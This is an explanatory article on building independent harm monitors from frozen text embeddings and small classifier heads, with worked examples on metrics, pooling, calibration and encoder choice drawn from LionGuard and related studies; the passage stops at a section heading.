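# How well general-purpose text embeddings support independent harm monitors

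## What an embedding-based harm monitor is

An embedding-based harm monitor is a program that reads the messages people exchange with a chatbot and flags any that look harmful. A ready-made model, the encoder, turns each message into a fixed-length list of numbers called a text embedding. A small classifier, the head, then uses those numbers to decide whether to flag the message. The operator trains only the head and keeps the encoder frozen, meaning its weights don't change. Because the monitor needs only text, a school or a clinic can run one on conversations with another company's chatbot.

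American schools already pay outside firms to monitor students' conversations with AI, whatever technique the firms use. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) reports on nearly 1.2 million student interactions with AI that Securly, an internet-filtering company, analysed in more than 1,300 districts between December 2025 and February 2026. ChatGPT accounted for 42% of them and Google's Gemini for 21%. Securly flagged about 2%, more than 24,000 queries, as possible signs of violence, cyberbullying or self-harm. In one, a student wanted help with an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts. The 2% figure doesn't measure how many of the flagged students were in danger, or how many others in danger went unnoticed.

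Schools have some reason not to leave monitoring to the chatbot's maker. Klein (2026), in *ChatGPT's 'Teen Mode' Is Unsafe for Students, Report Concludes*, writes that researchers found the chatbot failed to report unsafe interactions to parents in good time. Bloomberg Law's *Monitoring Students' AI Chats Is a Booming Business* (2025) describes schools turning to companies such as GoGuardian for software that scans students' chats and alerts adults. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 school-monitoring companies. Ten reported automated flagging by AI and six reported a human review team, but the paper noted that little research exists on whether the products work.

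### What makes a monitor independent

Provider moderation means the harm filters that an AI company runs on its own service or offers to developers. An independent monitor is a harm detector run by someone other than the provider of the model being monitored. Securly fits this definition when it reads ChatGPT conversations. It is less clear whether Securly fits for the 28% of interactions that went through its own product, Securly AI Chat.

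Independence here means that the operator controls the monitor, which can still make the same mistakes as the provider's. Prakash (2026), in *Monitoring LLM Safety with BERTopic*, groups chatbot logs by their embeddings and suggests checking the groups against cheap "silver" labels from moderation APIs, which return harm labels for a given text. This is reasonable as a check, but a classifier head trained on such labels would tend to copy the blind spots of the service that produced them. The operator's monitor would then mostly flag the same texts as the provider's. An operator who wants an independent assessment needs labels from another source.

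### From text to embedding

*EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent encoder from Google. The encoder splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A 24-layer neural network then computes 512 numbers for each token, taking into account the tokens on both sides. The encoder averages these across all tokens, maps the average to 768 numbers and rescales the result to length one to produce the embedding. A three-word message and a three-page one both become 768 numbers. The usual measure of similarity between two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. The text-only version has 271 million parameters, and a compressed form needs 191 MB of memory on a phone, so a school could run it without sending students' messages to another company.

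In *NV-Embed*, which describes an encoder from the chipmaker Nvidia, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2024) warn that the averaging step may dilute the information in key phrases. For a harm monitor, the key phrase could be one alarming sentence in a long, dull message. The paper's replacement for plain averaging raised the mean score over 56 benchmark tasks only from 71.7 to 72.3, but those tasks do not isolate that case.

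Where do the numbers get their meaning? An ordinary language model does not supply it ready-made. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, averaged the outputs of BERT, a 2018 language model, and compared the resulting similarities with human ratings of sentence pairs. The rank correlation was 54.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect, below the 61.3 that they got by averaging ready-made word vectors. Further training on about a million labelled sentence pairs lifted it to 74.9. The principle is easiest to see in another of their training objectives, which uses three texts at a time: an anchor *a*, a similar text *p* and a dissimilar text *n*. With *d* for the distance between two embeddings, training minimises

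max( d(a, p) − d(a, n) + 1, 0 ).

The loss reaches zero once the dissimilar text is at least one unit further from the anchor than the similar text is. Until then, each training step pulls the similar text closer to the anchor and pushes the dissimilar text away.

This pulling and pushing is known as contrastive training, and *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls it the dominant training method for modern sentence encoders. In the EmbeddingGemma 2 version, a query has one correct match and many wrong ones. Each candidate gets a weight that grows exponentially with its similarity to the query, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct match's share of the total weight.

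None of the training losses that Schechter Vera and colleagues describe is based on harm. Much of the early training data consists of pairs from web search, question answering, sentence similarity and code retrieval. In web search, a question about overdoses and a hospital's page on overdoses are a good pair, so training draws their embeddings together, even if the question comes from someone in danger and the page is there to help. Encoders can also preserve more than the topic. The sentence pairs that Reimers and Gurevych used had labels such as "contradiction", so the encoder had to separate sentences that share a subject but disagree. An embedding should therefore reflect harm to the extent that harm correlates with the subject, wording or meaning that training encouraged the encoder to preserve. This should work well for slurs and less well for a polite request with a bad purpose.

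Some encoders have been trained on harm labels. Lee, Roy and colleagues included ToxicConversations, a set of online comments labeled for toxicity, in NV-Embed's contrastive training. They paired each comment with the text of its correct label as the match and the text of the other label as the non-match. The same dataset is among the English tasks of *MMTEB* (2025), a standard benchmark for encoders. If such an encoder scores well on toxicity detection, the score partly reflects direct training on toxicity and is weak evidence of how well the encoder detects other harms.

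### What "linearly encoded" claims

The simplest head is a linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced as a tool for examining the layers of neural networks. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Logistic regression, the usual way to find the weights, also converts the sum into a probability. The weights define a direction in the embedding space, and the probe's result depends only on how far along that direction a text lies. Calling harm "linearly encoded" means that there is a direction with harmful texts towards one end and harmless texts towards the other.

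Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that the claim has a definite meaning only for a stated model, place in that model, feature and dataset. It is then true if some set of weights keeps the average error on that dataset below a chosen tolerance. For a sentence embedding, the place is always the encoder's final output, so anyone testing the claim must still specify the encoder, the definition of harm, the texts and the tolerance. The definition can matter a great deal. In one experiment the survey describes, on a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at telling "my" pieces from "yours". Similarly, a linear probe may be able to predict a label like "toxic" from an encoder's embeddings but not a related label like "hateful".

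The claim that a more complex classifier can recover the label is weaker than the claim that a linear probe can. *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings* (Galinkin and Sablotny, 2025) reports its best results from random forests, which are large collections of decision trees, trained on frozen embeddings to detect jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. This shows that the embeddings contain usable information about jailbreaks, but not whether a single direction carries it. Similarly, a linear probe's failure does not prove that the information is absent.

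Complex heads risk memorising their training data. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) reviews a control that scrambles the labels, so that a probe can succeed only by memorising, and measures how much worse the probe does than on the real labels. The gap tended to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear ones. Belinkov adds that the control suits properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend it to whole sentences, so testing on new text is probably a better safeguard for a harm monitor.

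Probe accuracy cannot establish the stronger claim that the encoder "understands" harm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that a model can hold information that its later computation never uses. This is acceptable for a monitor, because the head reads the information whether or not the encoder uses it. The greater concern is that the direction may track something that merely accompanied harm in the training data, such as angry vocabulary.

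### Sentence embeddings and activation probes

Much of the published work on probes for harm uses activation probes, which are trained on activations, the numbers inside a language model as it processes a text, instead of on a sentence embedding. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) took the vector at one layer of several Llama and Qwen models, averaged it over the last eight tokens of the prompt and fitted a linear classifier to the average. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a probe that reads a model's activations at each token of the answer as it is generated, and averages over consecutive tokens so that one odd value does not cause a false alarm.

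Both methods require access to the model's internals. A school whose students use ChatGPT lacks that access, but anyone with the text can compute an embedding. The school could run the same text through a different, openly available language model and probe that one, but the activations would not come from the model its students used. The two approaches can share an architecture, since EmbeddingGemma 2 starts from the weights of a language model, Gemma 4. But contrastive training changes what the final numbers represent, so an accuracy figure for activations may not hold for embeddings.

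Tsatsos trained activation probes on XSTest, a set of prompts that pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?". On harmful-sounding but benign prompts from another benchmark, the probes raised false alarms 29% to 42% of the time. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. Nothing in the training of a sentence encoder obviously prevents the same fault.

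### Measuring accuracy

Suppose a school tests its monitor on 1,000 messages, 20 of which are harmful. The base rate, the share of monitored texts that are harmful, is 2%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless | 20 | 960 | 980 |
| Total | 35 | 965 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful texts that the monitor flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, 15 of 35, or 43%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the monitor flags, 20 of 980, or about 2%. So even when a monitor's false positive rate is only 2%, most of its alarms can be false, and precision drops further as harm gets rarer. Accuracy is of little use here, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be right on 98% of messages, while this one is right on 97.5%.

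F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.55 in the example. Galinkin and Sablotny prefer it to accuracy because jailbreaks are a small minority in their data. However, detectors with similar F1 scores can have very different error rates. On ToxicChat, a collection of user prompts to a chatbot, two of their detectors had F1 scores of 0.28 and 0.33. The first caught 19% of the jailbreaks and flagged 0.2% of the other prompts, while the second caught 70% and flagged 4.6%. That difference would matter to a clinic afraid of missing a patient in crisis.

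All of these figures change with the threshold. AUC doesn't require choosing one. It is the chance that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Its weakness is that it measures false alarms as a fraction of the harmless texts, so 20 false alarms among 980 harmless messages hardly affect it, even though they outnumber the 15 correct ones. PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, reflects them better. Guessing gives a PR-AUC roughly equal to the base rate, so 0.30 would be poor on a balanced test set but far better than chance in this school.

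### What a judge of the monitor has to find out

The most basic test of a monitor is whether it detects the harm in labelled texts like those it was trained on. This test doesn't show whether the monitor still works on text from a new source, or on text that someone has reworded or misspelled. Checking new sources requires a held-out-source test, which uses a dataset that contributed no examples to training. Galinkin and Sablotny's best detector caught 78% of jailbreaks in test data drawn from the same sources as its training data, but 19% on ToxicChat. It also caught 96% on a third collection, JailbreakHub, but this isn't evidence about new sources because JailbreakHub and most of the training data come from the same earlier work.

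The monitor's recall doesn't show whether it catches harmful messages that the provider misses. Suppose the provider's filter also finds 15 of the 20 harmful messages in the table. If both systems find the same 15, the school's monitor adds only its 20 false alarms. If the monitor's 15 include the five that the provider missed, the two systems together find all 20. To tell these cases apart, the judge has to run both systems on the same messages and count the harmful ones that only the school's monitor flagged.

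## Building a monitor from frozen embeddings

Training a monitor's head takes little time. In *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026), which compared eleven frozen encoders on sentiment, each head took seconds to train on a two-core processor. It takes much longer to decide what counts as harm, find texts that show it and label them.

*LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually full account of the process from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. It describes a monitor for Singapore's everyday mix of English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Government services can run the monitor on both users' messages to a chatbot and the chatbot's replies, and it beat commercial moderation systems on most of the local tests.

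### Defining the harm

LionGuard 2 has six categories: hateful, sexual, self-harm, violence, insults and other misconduct. A text can belong to several of them or to none. Every category except violence and insults has two levels of severity. For example, level 1 of self-harm covers suicidal thoughts, and level 2 covers acts under way or imminent.

These definitions contain local judgements. "Hateful" covers attacks on eight traits listed in Singapore's constitution or employment guidelines. Sexuality is not one of them, so LionGuard 2 treats a slur against gay people as an insult. The previous version counted sexual orientation under "hateful" (Foo and Khoo, 2024, *LionGuard*). An operator who uses a ready-made head also adopts decisions like this one.

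Overlapping categories are harder for the head to separate. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks*, sorted Arabic prompts into seven categories with OpenAI embeddings and logistic regression. F1 was 0.98 for adult content but only 0.74 for "harm to others". They attribute the lower score to the breadth of that category, since bullying and fraud also harm others.

A text's subject and its harmfulness need separate labels. In the same Arabic data, a question about why television dramas romanticise suicide is in the self-harm category but is labelled safe. A school that labelled only the subject would train its monitor to flag a student writing an essay about such a drama.

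### Collecting and labelling texts

Harmful texts are rare even on forums known for abuse. Foo and Khoo collected 8.9 million comments from Singaporean forums, one of them notorious for abuse, and found that only a small minority were unsafe. They therefore took half of their 138,000 texts from threads that discussed controversial topics or contained offensive words, and the other half at random from the rest. Even then, only 82 texts received a self-harm label. A test set with 15% of the data would contain about 12 of them, so one extra miss would lower recall by about eight percentage points. An operator who cares most about a rare harm therefore has to search for examples of it.

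LionGuard 2 was trained on 26,207 texts. Of these, 20,333 are local forum comments and 3,776 come from public English datasets, including 924 posts from a Reddit collection on suicide. The remaining 2,098 are forum comments that a language model rewrote as requests to a chatbot, because people write differently to a chatbot than on a forum. The local comments contributed most of the accuracy.

The team also tried adding machine-translated Malay and Tamil texts to the training data. A head trained only on Singlish, the local English creole, had an F1 of 50.9 out of 100 on the Tamil version of RabakBench, a multilingual Singaporean safety benchmark. Adding the translations lowered F1 to 23.1. The team suspects that the translations often lost the toxicity or got the context wrong.

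Tan and colleagues first had six people and six language models label a sample of the data. They then used the Alt-Test, a statistical procedure that assesses whether a model can stand in for a human annotator, to pick the three models that agreed best with the people: Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. These three models labelled every text, and the team discarded any text on which they disagreed.

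Checking a model's labels against human labels is essential. Foo and Khoo dropped Llama 2 as a labeller after trying it on 200 deliberately difficult texts, 71.5% of which were unsafe. It labelled nearly all 200 texts unsafe, which gave it perfect recall but a precision of 73%, about the same as flagging everything.

Discarding texts with conflicting labels produces cleaner training data but also removes the hard cases. In the first LionGuard, this filter left 72% of the texts for training the safe/unsafe head. If the test set is filtered the same way, the score covers only texts that are easy to judge, while a school's counsellor will also see ambiguous ones. Keeping an unfiltered test sample with human labels is safer.

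The source of each class matters as much as the accuracy of the labels. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs on the operator's own hardware. Its training data has 13,000 harmful prompts from an Anthropic collection of attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and 13,000 harmless ones from AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. Because each class has its own source, a head could do well just by recognising the source's style. The logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.942, but it's unclear how much of that score comes from detecting harm. Taking harmful and harmless texts from the same sources would fix this problem.

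Near-copies of test texts in the training data also inflate scores. Foo and Khoo kept all comments from one thread in the same set. For LionGuard 2, Tan and colleagues removed texts whose embeddings were nearly identical and split the data by date.

### Choosing the unit of text

The operator has to decide whether each embedding represents a message, an exchange (a message and the chatbot's answer) or a window of several messages. "How many would it take?" is harmless by itself but alarming after a message about sleeping pills. A monitor that embeds single messages gives the question the same score in both cases, although it can point a reviewer to the exact message.

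Exchanges and windows keep the context, but the chatbot's answer is often much longer than the question and can dominate the embedding. A head might also learn to associate helpline numbers in answers with alarming messages. It would then do worst where the chatbot failed to detect the danger, which is where an independent monitor is most useful.

*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) warns about a related problem in judging the chatbot's answers. If most of the unsafe answers in the training data answer questions about weapons, and most of the safe ones answer questions about cooking, a head can separate the two by subject without detecting anything about safety. Collecting safe and unsafe answers to the same questions prevents this.

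An operator can try more than one unit of text. *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026) ran three encoders both on answers alone and on prompts and answers together. The labels have to fit whichever unit the operator picks. If an annotator judged a message without seeing the conversation, the label may be wrong for the window around it.

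### Pooling and dilution

Mean pooling is the step in which an encoder averages the numbers for its tokens:

e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n,

where hᵢ is the list of numbers for token i and n is the number of tokens. In a text of 400 tokens, a harmful sentence of 20 tokens supplies 20/400, or 5%, of the average.

If we ignore any later processing of the average, a linear probe's score for a text is the average of the scores its tokens would get separately. Suppose the harmful sentence makes up 5% of the tokens, its tokens average +6, the rest average −2, and the monitor flags any score above zero. The whole text scores 0.05 × 6 + 0.95 × (−2) = −1.6, so the monitor does not flag it.

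The 5% is a share of the token lists and does not measure influence exactly. Each list also reflects the surrounding text, so an alarming sentence can shift the numbers for the other 380 tokens, which may reduce the dilution.

Some encoders represent a text by the vector for its last token instead of an average over all tokens. AlDahoul and Zaki compared the two methods on Gemma models that they had fine-tuned, so these encoders weren't frozen. For separating safe from unsafe prompts, F1 averaged over the two classes was 0.92 with the last token and 0.91 with the mean. On hateful memes, the mean did better with Gemma 3 and the last token did better with Gemma 4. The paper's example prompts are one or two sentences long, so the comparison gives little evidence about dilution in long texts.

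A more direct remedy is to split the text into pieces, score each one and keep the highest score. The harmful sentence then makes up most of its piece, so the 380 harmless tokens can't mask it.

Splitting a text also causes more false alarms, because the head can make a mistake on any of the pieces. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces. If the errors are independent, it will flag a harmless text of 20 pieces with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Pieces of one text resemble each other, so the real rate is probably lower. To bring the rate for whole texts back to 1% under the same assumption, the head could flag only about one harmless piece in 2,000. That requires a higher threshold, which loses some of the recall that splitting gained.

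Splitting a text can also separate a threat from the sentence that explains it, such as one saying that the victim is a video game character. Overlapping the pieces reduces this risk, but the encoder must process some of the text twice. The operator should set the threshold using the highest score among each text's pieces, because the monitor will act on that score.

### Embedding and normalising

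Some encoders expect a prefix that states the task. For LionGuard 2 Lite, a version built on Google's EmbeddingGemma, the code on GovTech Singapore's *LionGuard* page puts a prefix before every text, marking the task as classification. The operator has to use the same prefix in training and in operation, since changing it changes the embeddings.

"Normalising" can refer to two operations. The first, which Ahmed and colleagues use, rescales each embedding to length one, so that only its direction matters. The second, which *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* calls standardising, subtracts each position's average over the training texts and divides by that position's standard deviation, so that positions with a large spread don't dominate. The operator should calculate these averages and standard deviations from the training texts alone and apply them unchanged to every new message.

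### Training the head

A logistic regression head turns an embedding e into a probability of harm:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·e + b))).

Here w is the list of weights, w·e is the linear probe's weighted sum, and b is a learned constant called the bias.

For example, an embedding with only three numbers, e = (0.6, 0, 0.8), has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If the monitor has weights w = (4, −1, 2) and bias b = −3, multiplying each weight by the matching number in the embedding gives 2.4, 0 and 1.6, which add up to 4.0. Adding the bias gives a score of 1.0, and p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73. A threshold of 0.5 on the probability is the same as a threshold of zero on the score, so this monitor would flag the text.

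Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is −ln(p) for a harmful text and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. The example text's loss is 0.31 if it is harmful and 1.31 if it is harmless. Each step changes the weights in proportion to (y − p)e, where y is 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one. If the example text is harmless, the change is proportional to −0.73 × (0.6, 0, 0.8), which lowers the first and third weights and leaves the second unchanged. The text then scores lower.

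A head with thousands of weights can fit noise in the data when it has few examples to train on. The usual defence is to penalise large weights, which matters more when data is scarce. AlDahoul and Zaki trained heads on OpenAI embeddings of 3,500 memes and got an F1 of 0.71 with the strongest penalty they tried, but 0.64 with the weakest. With nearly 17,000 prompts, the strength of the penalty changed F1 by only about 0.02.

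A more complex head only sometimes outperforms logistic regression. In the seven-category Arabic task, logistic regression beat random forests on every encoder that AlDahoul and Zaki compared, scoring 0.85 to 0.79 with OpenAI's. They suggest that the relationship between the embeddings and the labels is probably close to linear. Ahmed and colleagues got an F1 of 0.955 from their best classifier, which combines many small decision trees, against 0.942 from logistic regression. Galinkin and Sablotny's best jailbreak detectors were also random forests. A linear probe is a sensible place to start, and a more complex head is worth using only if it performs better on held-out data.

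Another option is to train a small module that rearranges the frozen embeddings. Shen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Semantic Embeddings for Principle Evaluation*, point out that an encoder may put a complaint about a "garbage situation" close to an attack that calls a person garbage. They train their module contrastively to group texts by label. It improved on the raw embeddings in all three of their tasks, but on the toxicity task it only slightly outperformed simpler methods that also train a layer on top of frozen embeddings.

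### LionGuard 2's head and speed

LionGuard 2 uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which produces 3,072 numbers for each text. These pass through two shared neural network layers and then into seven outputs, one for each of six categories and one that only classifies the text as safe or unsafe. This classifier has about 0.85 million parameters and takes up 3.2 MB. A linear probe on the same embeddings would need 3,073 parameters for each label.

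The two severity levels are ordinal, so a text at level 2 also counts as level 1. For each category that has levels, the head computes two probabilities: p₁, that the text reaches at least level 1, and p₂, that it reaches level 2. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.3, the text has a 50% chance of being at exactly level 1. A clinic could use this to send messages about suicidal thoughts to a counsellor's queue and messages about an attempt in progress to someone's phone. p₂ must never exceed p₁, but computing them separately doesn't guarantee this, so anyone copying the design has to enforce it, for example by computing p₂ as p₁ times a further probability.

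The safe/unsafe output sometimes contradicts the category outputs. It marked 4.2% of 43,075 benchmark texts unsafe although no category passed its threshold, and marked 0.7% safe although at least one did. Tan and colleagues kept the safe/unsafe output because it improved overall F1. The operator has to decide which output triggers an alert.

This head is not linear, so its success shows that a classifier can recover these harms from OpenAI's embeddings, but not that the embeddings encode them linearly. The logistic regressions of AlDahoul and Zaki are better evidence of linear encoding, though only for their encoders, labels and Arabic prompts.

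Retraining the head takes under two minutes on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning a guard model of similar accuracy took 16 hours on a specialised chip. When the monitor is running, embedding is the slowest step. Tan and colleagues report about 250 tokens a second for embedding on a single CPU, 15,000 for the head and 300 for the two together. The combined figure can't be right, because two steps run in sequence cannot be faster than the slower one. The separate figures imply about 246 tokens a second, or two seconds for a 500-token exchange. That is fast enough to alert a counsellor but slow for blocking an answer before the user sees it. Processing texts in batches would raise throughput. Ahmed and colleagues, who used a much smaller encoder on a graphics chip, needed about 53 milliseconds per prompt with logistic regression.

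Using OpenAI's encoder also means sending every text to OpenAI, which adds another company if a school is monitoring Gemini rather than ChatGPT. A head works only with the encoder that produced its training embeddings, so the operator would have to retrain it if OpenAI changed or withdrew the model. GovTech has since released LionGuard 2.1, which uses a Google encoder, and the Lite version, whose encoder an operator can download and run privately. Each has its own head, according to GovTech's *LionGuard 2* model list, and the Lite head has only 259,000 parameters.

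### Calibrating the probabilities and setting the threshold

A head is calibrated if its probabilities match how often texts are harmful, so that about 73% of the texts with p = 0.73 are harmful. Heads often lose calibration in deployment because builders change the mix of harmful and harmless texts for training. Tan and colleagues removed safe texts at random to improve recall, which left 13% of the training set unsafe. AlDahoul and Zaki gave extra weight to the rarer class, which has a similar effect.

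If only the mix of harmful and harmless messages has changed, multiplying a score's odds by the ratio of the new odds of harm to the old corrects it. A training set that is 13% harmful has odds of harm of 0.149, and a school where 2% of messages are harmful has odds of 0.0204. A score of p = 0.73 has odds of 2.72 to 1. Multiplying 2.72 by 0.0204/0.149 gives 0.37, which is a probability of 0.27, so the same text is now more likely harmless than harmful. Lowering the bias b by 2.0 makes this correction to every score.

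The correction fails if the texts themselves have changed. AlDahoul and Zaki's logistic regression caught 97% of unsafe prompts and correctly cleared 88% of safe ones on development data in which 80% of prompts were unsafe. It did much worse on the final test, where half were unsafe. They attributed the drop to the new balance, but with the same two rates, accuracy on an evenly split test would be about 92%. The replacement they adopted, which flags a prompt if it is close enough to its five nearest unsafe training examples, reached 85%. The new prompts therefore probably differed in other ways too. An operator can check for such changes by labelling a random sample of real messages and comparing the monitor's probabilities with the labels.

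The threshold depends on how many alerts the staff can check. Ahmed and colleagues chose 0.25 using validation data. They report that logistic regression at this threshold caught 94.7% of harmful prompts and flagged 5.4% of harmless ones, with a precision of 93.6% on roughly balanced data. In a school where 2% of prompts are harmful, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 26%, so about three in four alerts would be false.

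Their false-alarm figures need some caution. They report a precision of 95.2% for their best classifier at the same threshold, which implies some false alarms, but they also report that none of 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027, which implies none. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* recommends evaluating a held-out operating point, which means fixing the threshold first and then measuring recall and false alarms on texts that were not used to choose it.

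### Choosing the encoder

Tan and colleagues trained the same type of head on embeddings from six encoders. The table gives F1 out of 100 for the safe/unsafe decision.

| Encoder | Numbers per text | GovTech's own test | RabakBench, Singlish | RabakBench, Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 3,072 | 77.0 | 88.1 | 66.6 |
| Cohere embed-multilingual-v3.0 | 1,024 | 72.9 | 64.2 | 56.4 |
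| Cohere embed-v4.0 | 1,536 | 69.0 | 61.1 | 3.8 |
| BGE-M3 | 1,024 | 63.2 | 51.9 | 51.0 |
| Snowflake arctic-embed-l-v2.0 | 1,024 | 64.3 | 44.6 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 1,024 | 87.2 | 61.4 | 56.4 |

The Qwen3 row is unreliable. Its scores for Chinese, Malay and Tamil are identical to those of Cohere's version 3, which looks like a copying error. Its 87.2 on GovTech's own test would also make it the best encoder by ten points, but the paper's text ranks OpenAI's first. The table above leaves out Chinese and Malay because the paper swaps their scores between the encoder comparison and the main results. OpenAI's encoder scores 87.8 on Chinese and 78.4 on Malay in the former, and the reverse in the latter. The conference version by Tan and colleagues has the same problems, so anyone who needs these figures would need to ask GovTech or rerun the comparison.

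OpenAI's 24-point lead on Singlish is probably too large for such errors to explain. Tan and colleagues conjecture that longer embeddings capture finer distinctions. Length can't be the whole explanation, since Cohere's version 4 produces longer embeddings than its version 3 and did worse on every test. How closely an encoder matches translations of the same sentence didn't predict how well it classified harm either. On Malay and Tamil, OpenAI's encoder matched translations less closely than Cohere's version 3 and BGE-M3 did, but classified harm better.

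Newer comparisons suggest that the best encoder depends on the language. On the Arabic prompts, AlDahoul and Zaki also found OpenAI's encoder best at separating safe from unsafe, with an F1 of 0.93. A specialised Arabic encoder with embeddings a quarter as long reached 0.90, which may be close enough for a clinic that wants to keep its messages in-house. *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (2026) tested six frozen encoders, none of them OpenAI's. A Jina encoder was the most suitable for Lithuanian, while E5 did best overall in Russian and English. Tan and colleagues advise builders to repeat the comparison on their own data. Once the texts are labelled, testing another encoder takes only one pass over them and a few minutes of training.

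## How well embeddings separate toxic text

Most toxicity labels measure rudeness. *ShareChat* (2025), a study of chatbot conversations, used a classifier trained on online comments with six labels: toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult and identity attack. The broadest label, toxicity, covers any rude or disrespectful comment. Under this definition, a polite request for a poison recipe may not count as toxic, but a harmless teenager's frequent swearing does.

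The "unsafe" label in LionGuard 1, the first version of GovTech's monitor, is also mostly about rudeness. Foo and Khoo gave it seven categories. The "toxic" category covers rude, disrespectful or profane text, including any use of slurs. Of the 8,375 unsafe texts, 7,295 are "toxic", 537 are "hateful" and 153 are "violent". A high score on unsafe text is therefore weak evidence that a classifier detects threats.

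### How far annotators agree

People often disagree about whether a text is toxic. Foo and Khoo had 95 Singaporean workers label 11,997 texts, with three workers for each text. All three agreed on whether the text was safe in only 52.9% of cases. They agreed more often on single categories, 67.3% of the time for toxic and 70.6% for hateful.

This disagreement limits any monitor's score. The best possible answer matches all three workers when they agree, but only two of them when they split. Ignoring "I don't know" answers, even a perfect monitor would match a worker's judgement at most 52.9% + ⅔ × 47.1% of the time, or about 84%.

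This cap mostly doesn't apply to LionGuard 1's own test, which leaves out texts on which the labelling models disagreed. Foo and Khoo also report that the models' labels matched the workers' on 94.1% of the 3,332 texts where the workers all agreed with each other and the models did too. Those texts make up only 28% of the total.

An operator with several labels per text can keep the disagreement in the training data. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) describes earlier work on personal attacks that got a better classifier, even when measured by AUC, by training on the distribution of people's ratings instead of the majority vote. In logistic regression, this means setting y to 2/3 instead of 1 when two of three annotators call a text toxic.

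### LionGuard 1's encoders and heads

Foo and Khoo tried six frozen encoders. BGE Large and BGE Small are sentence encoders from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and BERT Large and BERT Base are general language models. HateBERT is a BERT model further trained on offensive Reddit comments, and SingBERT is one further trained on colloquial Singaporean and Malaysian English.

They trained three heads on each encoder's embeddings. The ridge head is linear. It chooses the weights w and bias b that minimise

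Σ(yᵢ − w·eᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is 1 for an unsafe text and −1 for a safe one, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and α sets the penalty on large weights. XGBoost adds up small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it. The third head is a neural network with one hidden layer.

The table gives PR-AUC for the safe/unsafe decision. About 8% of the texts with unanimous labels are unsafe, so guessing would score about 0.08.

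| Encoder | Parameters | Ridge | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE Large | 326 million | 0.819 | 0.816 | 0.792 |
| SingBERT | 110 million | 0.194 | 0.172 | 0.155 |
| BERT Large | 340 million | 0.183 | 0.174 | 0.152 |
| BERT Base | 110 million | 0.178 | 0.176 | 0.139 |
| BGE Small | 24 million | 0.171 | 0.175 | 0.138 |
| HateBERT | 110 million | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.082 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the ridge head on BGE Large caught 81% of the unsafe texts, and 63% of its flags were correct. OpenAI's moderation API scored a PR-AUC of 0.675 on the same texts, though the labels followed LionGuard's definitions, not OpenAI's.

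The choice of encoder mattered far more than the choice of head. HateBERT did no better than guessing, even though it was trained on abusive text. BGE Large did better than BERT Large, which is slightly bigger, so size alone can't explain the gap. The BGE family alone can't explain it either, since BGE Small also did badly. Foo and Khoo suggest that size and the type of pre-training both matter.

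The low scores also look suspiciously similar. With XGBoost, four quite different encoders scored between 0.172 and 0.176, and their scores for hateful text were all 0.112 or 0.113. A fault in the pipeline could explain this, so the experiment needs a rerun before anyone relies on the size of BGE Large's lead.

A weak score can also depend on which part of the model the vector comes from. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on 24 classification tasks. Taking the vector from a component 60% of the way through the network, instead of from the final output, raised average accuracy by 10.9 points on one Polish sentiment task and lowered it by 2.7 points on Korean sarcasm. None of the tasks was about toxicity, and gains of that size look small compared with the gap between HateBERT and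 BGE Large.

LionGuard 1's category scores are harder to interpret. The ridge head on BGE Large scored 0.827 for toxic, 0.514 for violent and 0.480 for hateful text. Only 0.4% of the texts are hateful, so 0.480 is far above what random guessing would score. But HateBERT scored 0.065 for hateful text, about 16 times the base rate, which is odd because its embeddings seemed to carry no information about toxicity.

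### Why it matters that the linear head kept up

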